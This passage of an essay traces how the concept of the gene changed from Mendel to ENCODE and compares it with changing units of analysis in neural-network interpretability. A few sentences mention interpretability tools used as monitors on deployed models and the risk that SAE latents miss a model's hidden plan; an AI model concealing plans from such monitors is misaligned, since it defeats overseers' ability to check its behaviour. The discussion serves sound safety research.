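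Anthropic's team followed with an update on its priorities on 3 December 2026, seven weeks after Cammarata's essay. In it, Jack Lindsey wrote that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work likely to produce benefits within 18 months. Work on tools that translate activations into text was progressing better. Anthropic already uses these tools as the basis for some of the monitors on its deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

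## The gene from Mendel's factor to several molecular concepts

### Elements, factors and a new word

Gregor Mendel crossed varieties of garden pea to study hybridisation, and published his results in 1866. Earlier breeders had compared whole plants, but Mendel chose varieties that differed in only one or a few traits, and he raised and counted many offspring. When he crossed purple-flowered plants with white-flowered ones, all the offspring had purple flowers. When he bred those offspring with one another, about three quarters of the next generation had purple flowers and one quarter had white.

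Mendel explained this 3:1 ratio by the plants' germ cells. Suppose a hybrid produces equal numbers of two kinds of germ cell, $A$ and $a$, which combine at random. A quarter of its offspring are then $AA$, half are $Aa$ and a quarter are $aa$. One $A$ is enough to make the flowers purple, so only the $aa$ plants have white flowers. Mendel used the word "elements" for whatever made the two kinds of cell differ, and he inferred them entirely from his counts. He did not claim to have found laws of heredity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* points out that he was studying hybrids and left further experiments to show whether other species behaved like peas.

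Botanists who got results similar to Mendel's in 1900 thought these explained heredity in general. William Bateson, who named genetics, at first wrote of "unit-characters", traits with alternative forms, only one of which a germ cell can transmit. This made the trait itself the unit of heredity. Bateson later attributed the dominant form to a "factor" in the germ cell and the recessive form to the factor's absence.

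In 1909 Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" for "something" in the germ cells that helps to determine a property of the organism. He wanted a term that implied no theory of what that something was. He also distinguished the genotype, an organism's hereditary makeup, from the phenotype, its observable traits, which also depend on the environment. Geneticists could then treat a difference in traits as a sign of a difference in genes without knowing how genes affected traits.

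### Places on a chromosome

In 1910 and 1911 Thomas Hunt Morgan found exceptions in mutant fruit flies to Mendel's rule that different traits are inherited independently. Some traits were inherited together more often than chance would predict, but not always. Morgan concluded that genes lie in a line along the chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus, and that paired chromosomes sometimes exchange segments. The farther apart two genes are, the more often an exchange occurs between them.

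Suppose a female fly has $A$ and $B$ on one chromosome and $a$ and $b$ on its partner, and a researcher mates her with a male that has only $a$ and $b$. If the two genes were independent, half of the offspring would inherit a new combination from her, $Ab$ or $aB$. If only 50 out of 1,000 do, the recombination frequency is 5 percent. Now take a third gene, $C$, with a frequency of 3 percent between $B$ and $C$. If the frequency between $A$ and $C$ is 8 percent, the order is $A$, $B$, $C$. If it is 2 percent, $C$ lies between the other two. Alfred Sturtevant, Morgan's student, published the first map based on this reasoning in 1913. (Over long distances the percentages no longer add up, because two exchanges can cancel out.)

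A gene was now a locus, a place on a map. By the 1930s researchers could match many loci to landmarks they saw on chromosomes under the microscope, but they still identified a gene by the difference it made to a trait.

A trait can depend on many genes, and most genes affect more than one trait. Quantities such as seed size depend on several genes, each of which adds a little. The philosopher Philip Kitcher notes in *Genes* (1982) that Morgan's group also attributed eye colour in fruit flies to many genes on different chromosomes. A mutation that turns a fly's eyes white therefore shows that a change at one locus is enough to remove the colour, but not that this locus produces the colour by itself. Perbal (2011), in *Pour une mouvance pragmatique du gène*, traces talk of a "gene for" a trait to a confusion between the inheritance of a difference and the inheritance of the trait itself.

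A few biologists doubted that chromosomes consisted of separate genes. Some genes had different effects after moving to a new position, and Richard Goldschmidt argued in 1938 that the chromosome acts as a whole.

### One gene, one enzyme

Another approach was to look for something closer to the gene than eye colour. In 1908 Archibald Garrod found that some disorders of human metabolism follow Mendel's rules. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum looked for similar defects in a bread mould by checking which nutrients the mutants needed to grow.

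Suppose the mould makes a nutrient Z in two steps, from X to Y and from Y to Z. A mutant that grows on Y or Z but not on X can't carry out the first step, and one that grows only on Z can't carry out the second. Each step relies on an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. If each mutation blocks one step, this suggests that each gene directs the production of one enzyme. Biologists later changed "one gene, one enzyme" to "one gene, one polypeptide", because a protein can consist of several chains, called polypeptides.

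This gave geneticists a second way to identify a gene, by its immediate product instead of by a trait that might depend on dozens of other genes.

### Benzer's experiments on a virus

By the early 1950s geneticists disagreed about whether recombination could divide a gene. Petter Portin describes the classical gene as the smallest indivisible unit of transmission, recombination, mutation and function. Kitcher thinks this is too simple. He argues that most classical geneticists believed a mutation changed only part of a gene, though some held that recombination never occurred inside one.

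The recombination rule could mislead a geneticist who had too few flies. In 1913 Sturtevant classed the eye-colour mutations "white" and "eosin" as variants of one gene because he had seen no recombination between them. He would probably have seen some in a larger experiment. When geneticists later found recombination in such cases, some favoured counting two genes, while others favoured accepting that recombination can split a gene.

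Meanwhile, work on bacteria and viruses had shown that the genetic material is DNA. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed a structure for it, using X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin, Maurice Wilkins and their co-workers. DNA has two strands of nucleotides, each containing one of four bases. The bases pair across the strands, A with T and C with G, so each strand can serve as a template for a new partner. But nobody knew how distances on a genetic map related to nucleotides.

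Seymour Benzer, a physicist by training, took this up in *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955). He studied the rII region of T4, a virus that attacks the bacterium *E. coli*. Normal T4 makes holes, called plaques, in a layer of either of two *E. coli* strains, B and K12. Viruses with a mutation in rII make unusually large plaques on B and none on K12.

When two different rII mutants infect the same bacterium, their DNA occasionally recombines between the two mutations and produces a normal virus. Only normal viruses make plaques on K12, so the rare recombinants are easy to see. *Benzer Phage System* (Qiao, 2025) puts the limit of detection at about one in 100 million, a frequency too low to detect by counting flies.

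The lowest recombination frequency Benzer observed was about 0.013 percent. He took T4 to have 200,000 nucleotide pairs and estimated the length of its whole map at 200 units of 1 percent each, or 0.001 percent per pair. The two closest mutations were therefore about

$$\frac{0.013}{0.001} = 13$$

nucleotide pairs apart. Later researchers put the map at 1,500 units, which brings the distance down to less than two pairs. Recombination can evidently cut almost anywhere, so it can't mark where one gene ends and the next begins.

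### The cis-trans test

To find the boundaries, Benzer used a test that the fly geneticist Edward Lewis had developed. It shows whether two mutations damage the same function:

1. Infect K12 with a normal virus and a virus that has both mutations. This is the cis arrangement, with both mutations on one chromosome. The normal virus supplies whatever the other lacks, and both multiply.
2. Infect K12 with two viruses that have one mutation each. This is the trans arrangement.
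3. If the viruses in step 2 multiply well, each supplies what the other lacks, so the mutations lie in different functional units.
4. If they don't, both viruses lack the same thing, so the mutations lie in the same unit.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of mutations, and mark the results on the recombination map.

The cis arrangement is a control. If viruses in this arrangement also failed to multiply, the cause might be a harmful effect of one of the mutations, and the failure in trans would not show whether the mutations affect the same function.

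Benzer's mutations fell into two groups. Mutations in the same group could not make up for one another, while any mutation in group A could be paired successfully with any in group B. Each group also occupied its own continuous stretch of the map, and the two stretches lay side by side. Benzer later introduced the word "cistron", from "cis" and "trans", for a stretch of this kind, along with names for the units of mutation and recombination:

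| Unit | Definition | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muton | The smallest piece whose alteration produces a mutant | Possibly a single nucleotide pair |
| Recon | The smallest piece that recombination can exchange but not divide | About a dozen pairs at most in 1955; less than two after the correction |
| Cistron | A stretch within which mutations fail the trans test | Hundreds of pairs or more |

Only "cistron" caught on to any extent, as a name for the gene as a unit of function.

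Benzer also tested whether the parts inside a gene form a line, as genes do on a chromosome. In *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure*, from 1959, he ignored distances and asked only whether two mutants could produce a normal virus by recombination. They can't if both lack some of the same DNA, because neither has an intact copy of it. Suppose the damage in mutant 1 overlaps the damage in mutant 2, and 2 overlaps 3, but 1 and 3 don't overlap. A line in the order 1, 2, 3 explains this. With many mutants, a branched structure could produce patterns of overlap that no line can. The results fitted a line. An obituary, *Seymour Benzer 1921–2007*, reports that he eventually mapped about 20,000 mutants and deletions.

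Kitcher illustrates a weakness of the cis-trans test with "leaky" mutations, which produce an abnormal protein that still partly works. If two leaky mutations affect the same protein, the trans arrangement may look normal, and the test will wrongly place them in different cistrons. Benzer avoided this by mapping mutations that weren't leaky. Researchers could also examine the protein itself, but that would mean giving up the classical method of finding genes through visible traits. The boundaries of a cistron thus depend partly on which traits the researcher examines.

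### The code and the operon

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and in 1958 Crick proposed that the order of bases in DNA is a code for the order of amino acids. In 1961 he and his co-workers showed that three bases specify one amino acid. The same year, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA made only of the base U to a cell extract and obtained a chain of a single repeated amino acid. By 1967 biologists had worked out what each sequence of three bases specifies.

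They also knew the main steps by which a cell uses the code. It copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA (transcription), then builds a protein from the RNA (translation). Translation begins at a start signal and ends at a stop signal. The DNA from one signal to the other is called an open reading frame.

This led to the classical molecular gene, a continuous stretch of DNA that serves as the template for one product. The product is usually a polypeptide, but some genes code for RNA that has its own function. Once researchers could read DNA sequences, they could find such genes by computer, without relying on a mutant or visible trait.

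François Jacob and Jacques Monod had already found a complication in 1961. *E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is available. Otherwise, a repressor protein binds to the operator, a piece of DNA near the genes for these enzymes, and keeps the cell from transcribing them. Lactose, or a substance derived from it, makes the repressor release the operator. Jacob and Monod called the operator and the genes it controls an operon.

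The operator doesn't code for a protein, yet a mutation in it can change whether the bacterium makes the enzymes. By the standard of Morgan's group, such a mutation would be evidence of a gene, but by the molecular standard, the operator either lies outside the genes or is shared by several of them. In animals and plants, some regulatory DNA lies closer to a different gene than to the one it regulates.

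### Split genes

In 1977 researchers studying viruses discovered that messenger RNA can match several separate pieces of DNA. The cell first transcribes the whole stretch, then cuts out some parts and splices the rest together. Walter Gilbert called the removed parts introns and the remaining parts exons. Most human genes have this structure, so the template for a protein is usually not continuous.

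Cells can also splice the same RNA in different ways. If a gene has four exons, one tissue may join exons 1, 2 and 4 while another joins 1, 3 and 4. One gene then produces two polypeptides, contrary to the old slogan "one gene, one polypeptide". Counting two genes could preserve the slogan, but they would share exons 1 and 4.

Other discoveries contradicted further assumptions:

| Discovery | What happens | Assumption it contradicts |
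| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping genes | Two products use the same DNA, read from opposite strands or in different groups of three bases | Each piece of DNA belongs to one gene |
| Nested genes | A whole gene lies inside an intron of another | Genes follow one another like beads on a string |
| Trans-splicing | The cell joins pieces of separate RNA molecules, sometimes from different chromosomes | A gene has a single location |
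| RNA editing | The cell changes bases in the RNA after transcription | The DNA alone fixes the sequence of the product |
| Transposons | Pieces of DNA move, or copy themselves, to other places | A gene stays where it is |

Biologists could treat many of these as exceptions while they knew only a few examples. In the human gene CDKN2A, for instance, alternative splicing lets the cell read a shared stretch of DNA in two different groupings of three letters, producing two completely different proteins. CDKN2A is two genes if we count by protein but one if we count by DNA, and a single mutation can damage both proteins.

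### The gene count and ENCODE

Biologists expected the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, to find many more genes than it did. Perbal cites early estimates of about 100,000 and later ones of about 40,000. Counts after the project ranged from 21,000 to 24,500, not many more than the roughly 20,000 genes of the tiny worm *C. elegans*. These figures include only genes for proteins, because too little was known about genes for RNA, and they count all the spliced versions of a gene as one. The low number thus gave biologists another reason to study splicing and regulation.

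In 2007 the ENCODE (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) project published a detailed study of 1 percent of the human genome. *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* (Gerstein et al., 2007) summarises the findings. Cells transcribed most of the DNA in that sample, and only about half of the spliced RNA came from known genes. One team looked for the starting points of transcripts at 399 well-studied protein-coding loci in 12 tissues. More than half of the loci had an additional starting point upstream of the known one in at least one tissue. Some transcripts began two or three genes away and ran across the genes in between.

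If overlapping transcripts belong to the same gene, large parts of a chromosome merge into one gene. But the findings challenge the molecular concept of the gene less than this suggests. Many of the long transcripts code for the same protein as the shorter ones and differ only in an untranslated end. Some may have no function. The amount of transcription detected also depended on the thresholds researchers chose for noisy measurements. The number of known transcripts grew to an average of 5.4 per locus, but the number of protein-coding loci hardly changed. ENCODE made it hard to maintain that genes are separate blocks with untranscribed DNA between them, but it gave little reason to doubt that particular pieces of DNA code for particular proteins.

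### Proposals for one definition, or for another word

Gerstein and colleagues wanted a simple definition that would keep existing genes as genes, apply to viruses and bacteria as well as humans, and let people count genes. They proposed defining a gene as all the stretches of a genome that together encode "a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". To apply this definition, one starts with the finished proteins and RNAs, traces each back to the DNA that encodes it, and combines the stretches of DNA wherever products of the same type overlap.

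In their example, a region of DNA yields five proteins and one functional RNA. Three of the proteins use overlapping selections of segments A, B and C, so these segments form one gene. Of the other two proteins, one uses only D and the other only E, so D and E are separate genes, although their transcripts share an untranslated stretch. The RNA uses segments X and Y, which overlap A and E but form a fourth gene because the definition treats proteins and RNAs separately.

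Under this definition CDKN2A is one gene, and a gene can be spread over several chromosomes. The gene excludes introns, untranslated ends and regulatory DNA, though Gerstein and colleagues call the last two "gene-associated". The definition's weak point is the word "functional". They concede that proving a product has no function is almost impossible, so a final count of genes may take a long time. For now, the definition does not meet their own requirement that people should be able to count genes.

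A blog post with the same title, Sandwalk's *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* (2007), defends a simpler definition, shared by many biochemists, in which a gene is a DNA sequence that a cell transcribes to produce a functional product. Introns are included because cells transcribe them. The definition suits most genes but is hard to apply to trans-splicing, where the product comes from more than one sequence. It also does not specify what counts as functional.

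Keller and Harel (2007), in *Beyond the Gene*, proposed giving up both the concept of the gene and the word "gene". Their replacement, the "genetic functor" or "genitor", is meant to separate what an organism inherits from what it does with that inheritance. Eva Neumann-Held had suggested keeping the word but applying it to the whole process that yields a product, which would make it hard to say where a gene begins and ends. Kitcher observed in 1982 that molecular biologists often avoided the issue by asking about "the genetic material" instead of genes.

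The word "gene" has remained in use, and Perbal reports two reasons the philosopher Jean Gayon gives for keeping it. Scientists understand one another when they use it, even if they disagree about its definition, and databases need some definition of a gene to label sequences.

### The concepts in use today

The instrumental gene is the successor to Johannsen's and Morgan's concepts of the gene. Researchers identify it by the difference it makes to a trait, without needing to know its sequence. It may turn out to be part of a coding region, a regulatory region or even a large chromosomal rearrangement. Breeders, medical geneticists and evolutionary biologists use this concept to follow inheritance and predict traits. *C.H. Waddington's differences with the creators of the modern evolutionary synthesis* (Bard, 2017) describes how mid-twentieth-century population geneticists defined genes by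 traits on which selection could act.

The classical molecular gene is the standard concept for labelling genomes and comparing them across species. Both tasks need rules that people or programs can apply to a sequence, and an open reading frame is much easier to find than every function of a gene's product. Philosophers also call the classical molecular gene the nominal gene when it is used this way.

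The philosopher Lenny Moss divides the concepts differently, into gene-P and gene-D. A gene-P predicts a phenotype, much as the instrumental gene does. One of Perbal's examples is BRCA1, treated as a gene for breast cancer. Many changes in its DNA can raise the risk, so "the gene for breast cancer" in this sense has no single sequence. A gene-D is a resource for development that has a definite sequence but isn't tied to a particular trait. The gene for N-CAM, a protein that helps cells stick together, is the template for about a hundred versions of that protein, which the body uses in many places.

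In Moss's terms, a gene-P for blue eyes predicts eye colour, while a gene-D contains the template for a protein. Blue eyes can result when a gene product is missing and the rest of development carries on without it. People who make the common mistake of confusing gene-P with gene-D may wrongly conclude that some piece of DNA contains instructions for making blue eyes.

Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz proposed the postgenomic gene in 2006 for research on the complications of transcription and splicing. They start from a product and define its gene as the image of that product in the DNA, even if that image is in several pieces. In *The emergence of the postgenomic gene*, Bellazzi (2022) quotes their later description of genes as "things an organism can do with its genome". Bellazzi goes further and argues that a gene exists only in the right cellular context, when a cell expresses the DNA.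 This fits the biology of splicing, but it would be inconvenient for a database, since the same DNA could be a gene in a liver cell and not in a nerve cell. The postgenomic concept also includes no procedure for finding genes, and even researchers who study complicated transcripts usually start with genes already listed in a database.

A 2004 survey by Stotz and colleagues found that biologists in different subfields prefer different concepts of the gene, but a single project may need several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by the philosopher Marcel Weber, describes a typical course of research on development. Biologists start with a mutation that changes a fruit fly's body and use crosses to find its place on a chromosome. They then isolate the DNA and identify the gene's product. They often find that the fly also uses the gene in many other tissues and at other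 times, for purposes they had no reason to suspect from the original mutant.

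## Where the two histories match and where they differ

A biologist may need several concepts of the gene in a single project, and interpretability researchers use the word "feature" just as flexibly. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four things called features: a single neuron, a linear direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. They use the word in a fifth sense, for any subspace of a representation, whether or not a person can interpret it. They think the ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

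The number of features in GPT-2 small depends on how a feature is defined. The model has 36,864 if features are MLP neurons, infinitely many if they are directions, and whatever number the researcher chose if they are SAE latents. Biologists also disagree about whether CDKN2A is one gene or two, but once they agreed to count protein-coding genes, their totals for the human genome differed by less than 20 percent.

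### Cells as the first comparison

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues modeled their three claims about neural networks on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of larger organisms. Biologists still accept both claims. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong. Olah and colleagues took this to show that a bold claim can be worth stating even if it turns out to be false. They also meant their own claims partly as advice about how to study networks, so the claims could be useful without being strictly true.

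Six years later, the claims Olah and colleagues made have a mixed record too. The claim about circuits has done best, since researchers have found many circuits that predict the effects of interventions, although most are incomplete. Some language models represent days and months as circles, which contradicts the claim that every feature is a single direction. The universality claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, failed for most neurons in GPT-2, though it may hold for other units. To explain why universality matters, Olah and colleagues noted that if every species had cells with completely different organelles, biologists might study only the few species they cared about most.

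The gene is a closer match than the cell in one important respect, because Mendel, like a researcher who looks for directions in a network, had no visible boundaries to go by. He had to infer his elements from counts of peas, whereas Robert Hooke could see the boundaries of cells under a microscope and draw them. Philosophers have written a great deal about how the concept of the gene changed, but the applications to "feature" below are not theirs.

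### Kuhn's revolutions

*Zoom In* also borrowed from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn distinguished normal science, when a community shares a paradigm, from periods when it has none, either because the field is young or because a crisis has weakened the old paradigm. He also argued that concepts from before and after a revolution are incommensurable. In the strongest version of this claim, scientists on the two sides are talking about different things even when they use the same words. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled a field without a paradigm, since researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results.

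That description still fits. In 2026 Nanda and Cammarata could not agree on what counts as a neuron with a single meaning. One could also describe 2023 to 2025 as a short-lived paradigm. Sparse autoencoders gave much of the field its research problems, anomalies such as absorption accumulated, and a leading team then moved on. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay written in a personal capacity by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, calls the search for linear features the field's "dominant paradigm".

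Much stayed the same when researchers changed units. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE latents on the same sentences, using the same measures of faithfulness and completeness. If the two units had belonged to incommensurable paradigms, researchers would have had no common standard for comparing them.

Kuhn's model fits genetics even less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that much of the terminology and many practices survived each change of theory, and that geneticists do not seem to have experienced these changes as sharp breaks. Bateson rejected the chromosome theory but could still argue about it with Morgan's group. The philosopher Richard Burian takes this as a sign that both sides were talking about the same things.

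Other philosophers proposed that molecular genetics had absorbed the older theory by explaining it. Kenneth Schaffner identified the genes of classical genetics with sequences of DNA. David Hull objected that a classical phenomenon such as dominance can result from many molecular arrangements, and that one arrangement can be involved in several classical phenomena. Translating between units is easier in networks, since anyone can write out an SAE latent's direction as a list of neurons, but the list doesn't show which unit gives the better explanation.

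### What a use of the word refers to

Kitcher's account explains how a word can keep referring to the same thing while the theory behind it changes. It starts from a theory of reference associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this theory, someone who believes that tigers are spotted, plant-eating dogs can still talk about tigers, because they learned the word from a community in which some people can recognise tigers. Kitcher adds that scientists keep making new links between a word and the world. One use of "gene" may go back to a breeding experiment and another to a definition. Kitcher calls all the events that can fix what a word's uses refer to its reference potential, and defines conceptual change as a change in this set of events.

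Sturtevant's mistake about the mutations "white" and "eosin" shows how a word can come to refer to different things in different sentences without anyone deciding to change its meaning. Sturtevant used "gene" to mean a segment that recombination cannot divide. Later geneticists cited white and eosin as two variants of one gene. Their use of the word derived from his experiment, so it covered a segment that recombination can in fact divide.

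"Feature" has a similar history. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any single number that depends on it. This is looser than the essay's claim that features are directions. A researcher could therefore specify what the word referred to by pointing to a curve detector, by giving a definition, or, later, by citing a latent in a published dictionary. This caused no problems while these methods seemed to pick out the same things. Feature splitting, and the different latents produced by different random seeds, showed that they do not.

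On Kitcher's account, scientists can reasonably respond to such a discovery in two ways. They can narrow the word, as Benzer did when he gave the units of function and recombination separate names, or they can accept the ambiguity because each use serves a purpose. Interpretability researchers have done both. Some call an entry in an SAE's list a "latent", and the essay on the strong feature hypothesis calls a direction an "atom" and keeps "feature" for the concept the direction may represent. Others still use "feature" for all of these.

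Kitcher thinks the ambiguity of "gene" is harmless because biologists can describe the DNA itself whenever the word causes trouble. Interpretability researchers can similarly name a vector and a layer. This clears up what they are referring to, but they can still disagree about whether the network uses the vector.

### Why the reference keeps moving

According to Marcel Weber, "gene" first referred to whatever caused the patterns in Mendelian crosses. Its reference narrowed when geneticists added criteria based on chromosomes, widened to include the genes of bacteria and viruses, and narrowed again to DNA that determines the sequence of a protein. Weber calls this floating reference and attributes it to evolution, which produces variation in the genetic material. Biologists can therefore sort that material in several ways, each grouping things that share some causal disposition. Species are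 hard to define for much the same reason.

The reference of "feature" has changed faster than that of "gene", moving from neurons to directions, then to the directions in a trained dictionary, and then to latents that span several layers or models. Part of Weber's explanation also applies to neural networks, since training adjusts the weights to improve performance, and nothing in an ordinary training procedure requires the resulting network to divide into neat parts. But the explanation depends on each classification picking out a real causal similarity. Researchers have not yet shown this for SAE latents in general, and the high label scores that Heap and colleagues obtained from random networks are a reason to doubt it.

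According to Ingo Brigandt, a scientific concept has a reference, a role in inferences and an epistemic goal, which is what researchers want to find out or explain with it. He considers a change in the concept rational if the new version serves the goal better. Classical geneticists used "gene" to predict patterns of inheritance, and molecular biologists use it to explain how DNA gives rise to RNA and proteins. Brigandt argues that the goal shifted gradually from predicting inheritance to explaining this process.

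This account makes some disputes about features easier to judge. SAE latents did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, but they have an advantage when researchers don't know what to look for. Parameter components at least have the right form for editing weights. The goals of interpretability have also changed, less gradually than those of genetics, with two leading teams turning to practical safety work within about a year of each other. A unit that loses support after such a change may still be the best for its original purpose.

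### Genes and units as difference makers

According to Kenneth Waters, genetic experiments explain differences in traits by differences in genes. A mutation explains why some flies in a population have white eyes and others red ones, but not why flies have eyes. Waters argues that classical and molecular genetics share this principle, which is how molecular genetics can explain what classical genetics describes.

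Activation patching works in the same way. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced latents for Texas with latents for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The swap explains the difference between these two answers, but not how the model produces a city's name at all or how it writes English.

Waters's principle also implies that crosses and patching can miss things that don't vary. If every fly in a stock has the same version of a gene, crosses within that stock can't reveal it. Likewise, patching a unit has no effect if its activation is the same on both prompts. In the transformer that Miller and colleagues built by hand, patching could therefore omit from the circuit a connection that carries only token positions. Zero ablation finds such a unit, and deleting a gene might similarly reveal one that crosses miss.

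Waters's account is the most useful of the four for interpreting experiments, because it applies to every unit researchers can patch and doesn't require them to settle first whether the unit is real.

### Likenesses and their limits

In his Nobel lecture, quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, Morgan said that for genetic experiments it "does not make the slightest difference" whether the gene is a hypothetical unit or a material particle. Researchers who use SAE latents to sort through transcripts don't need to settle whether the latents are real either, because a latent only has to lead them to something worth reading. Ignoring the question is riskier if they want to rule out a hidden plan, because a list of convenient fictions could omit it. The comparison also doesn't extend to neurons and heads, which are parts of the architecture that researchers didn't have to infer.

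Researchers in both fields expected one unit to fill several roles, but found that different units filled them. Benzer found that recombination can divide a unit of function. In networks, the best unit for reading a concept may not be the best one for steering or for following a computation. The similarity is fairly loose, though, because Benzer separated the roles by measuring the same region more finely, while interpretability researchers mostly separated them by trying their units on new tasks.

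Many-to-many relations are also common in both fields. Geneticists accepted them and kept the gene, while interpretability researchers took polysemantic neurons as a reason to look for another unit. Geneticists could accept them because they could also identify a gene by its place on a map, and they did not expect it to have one readable meaning. A neuron has a definite place in the architecture too, but researchers objected to it because people couldn't read it. That is a problem for explanation, but it doesn't show that the neuron is a poor unit of computation.

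Genetics has a parallel to backup heads. Deleting a gene often affects development less than biologists expect, because the gene's products belong to large networks that can compensate for the loss. In both fields, finding that a single deletion has no effect is not good evidence that the deleted part does nothing.

Researchers also keep using older concepts to find new units, as when biologists trace a mutation to a stretch of DNA. Similarly, Cao and colleagues checked their parameter components against the indirect object circuit of attention heads. The two kinds of unit overlap only partly, but enough for one to guide the search for the other.

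### Differences in material, order and stability

Geneticists worked with genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of, whereas anyone who has a neural network's file knows every weight exactly from the start. No discovery about the material can therefore do for interpretability what the structure of DNA did for genetics. The closest counterpart would be finding a general rule, like the genetic code, for determining what a pattern of weights does. Nobody knows whether networks have such a rule. Biologists could work out the genetic code because all the organisms they first studied used nearly the same one, but each training run starts from different random weights.

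The units also came in a different order. Genetics began with an inferred factor and moved towards a physical structure. Interpretability began with a part of the architecture, moved to abstractions that researchers fit to data, and then partly returned to that first unit. These changes took about 14 years, with several units in use at once, so researchers often took up a new unit before thoroughly testing the previous one. Gene concepts overlap today too, but researchers had studied most of them experimentally for decades before the next one appeared.

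A more serious difference is that the units in interpretability depend more on the procedure that finds them. SAE latents and parameter subcomponents both vary when researchers change only the random seed, whereas two laboratories that sequence the same piece of DNA expect to get the same letters. Some results in genetics also depend on researchers' choices, such as the boundaries of a cistron when mutations are leaky, or the amount of transcription that ENCODE detected. But biologists can usually say which choice made the difference, while a random seed has no scientific meaning. Neurons within a given network don't have this problem, although they differ between networks.

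Finally, biologists still accept their reasons for giving up the simplest picture of genes, as separate beads on a string, because splicing and overlapping genes are well established. The case for moving away from the neuron is less secure. It relied on polysemantic neurons and superposition, and Cammarata, who helped make that case in 2020, now disputes it. If he is right, even if only about most neurons, part of the move from neurons to latents was unnecessary.

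### What drove each change

The table lists the main reasons for each change of unit. The dates overlap because the older units stayed in use.

| Field | Change | Main reasons | Kind of reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetics | Trait to factor, 1900s | Hybrids pass on forms of a trait that they don't show | Experimental result |
| Genetics | Factor to place on a chromosome, 1910–1913 | Some traits are inherited together more often than chance predicts | Unexpected result |
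| Genetics | Place to source of an enzyme, 1941 | Visible traits depend on too many genes to show what one gene does | New question |
| Genetics | One unit to cistron, recon and muton, 1950s | Recombination happens inside units of function | Finer measurement |
| Genetics | Cistron to coding stretch of DNA, 1953–1967 | The structure of DNA and the genetic code | Discovery of the material and its code |
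| Genetics | One molecular concept to several, 1977–2007 | Splicing, overlapping genes and widespread transcription | Unexpected results |
| Interpretability | Neuron to direction, 2013–2022 | Word vectors, neurons that seemed to have several meanings, superposition | Results and theory |
| Interpretability | Neuron to attention head, 2021 | Heads are few, and their effects are easy to separate | Convenience |
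| Interpretability | Neuron to SAE latent, 2023 | Superposition implied that sparsity would reveal the true directions | Theory and a new tool |
| Interpretability | SAE latent to transcoder or crosscoder feature, 2024 | Latents do not show how an MLP computes, and they repeat across layers | New question |
| Interpretability | Learned feature to parameter component, 2025 | A transcoder may compute its output differently from the network | Doubts about faithfulness |
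| Interpretability | Back to the neuron, 2025–2026 | Fairer measurements, better rankings, doubts about superposition | Better measurement |
| Interpretability | To written descriptions and units chosen for the task, 2025–2026 | Weak results on practical tests, slow progress towards a full account | New aim |

In genetics, most changes to the concept of the gene followed a result that was hard to reconcile with the old concept. In interpretability, theory and convenience had more influence on the choice of unit. Superposition is the clearest example, because the best evidence for it came from small networks that Elhage and colleagues had designed to require it. A change that depends on a theory is easier to reverse than one that depends on a result, which helps explain why interpretability researchers could return to the neuron while geneticists could not return to the indivisible gene.

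### Why the cis-trans test has no exact counterpart

Benzer's cis-trans test resembles tests that remove parts of a network in combination, since both involve damaging two things and seeing what still works. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 4 points above the wrong answer's, and removing either of two units alone lowers this lead by 2. If removing both also lowers it by 2, the units probably belong to the same route through the network. If removing both lowers it by 4, they probably contribute separately. If instead neither removal has any effect alone but removing both lowers the lead by 4, each unit can compensate for the loss of the other.

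These comparisons show how two units interact, but a researcher can make them only after deciding what the units are. The cis-trans test helps researchers find the units. It works because the gene products of two damaged viruses mix freely inside one bacterium, so the experimenter does not need to know what the products are.

One could try the same thing with two copies of a network, each missing a different weight, by letting each copy supply the activations that the other gets wrong. But activations don't mix by themselves, so the researcher has to choose which ones to transfer. This choice already divides the network into parts, and using the result as evidence for those parts would be circular.

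The removal test in parameter decomposition checks whether the network still works no matter which combination of supposedly unneeded pieces is removed. It can rule out a bad way of dividing the network, but it can't single out one of several good ones.

Benzer also had the advantage that the groups he found with the cis-trans test formed continuous stretches on the recombination map. Because the two methods could have disagreed, their agreement was strong evidence that the groups were real. Interpretability has few results of this kind. One is that some transcoder latents, which are learned from inputs and outputs, closely match individual neurons. Such matches are better evidence for a unit than a high score on the objective that produced it.

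### The strong feature hypothesis

Having many units would be easier to accept if the network actually computed with one of them and the rest were approximations. The strong feature hypothesis is close to this view. It combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are directions, with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both are true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation, and researchers could check a model's safety by going through the list.

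*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts the stronger claims. One reason is that concepts have no natural size. "Dog" may be one concept or a combination of breeds, and a wide enough SAE could give every data point its own latent, which would explain nothing. Another reason is that some variables have a clear role but no meaning outside the program. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who looked only at the text that activates it might never work out that it is a counter.

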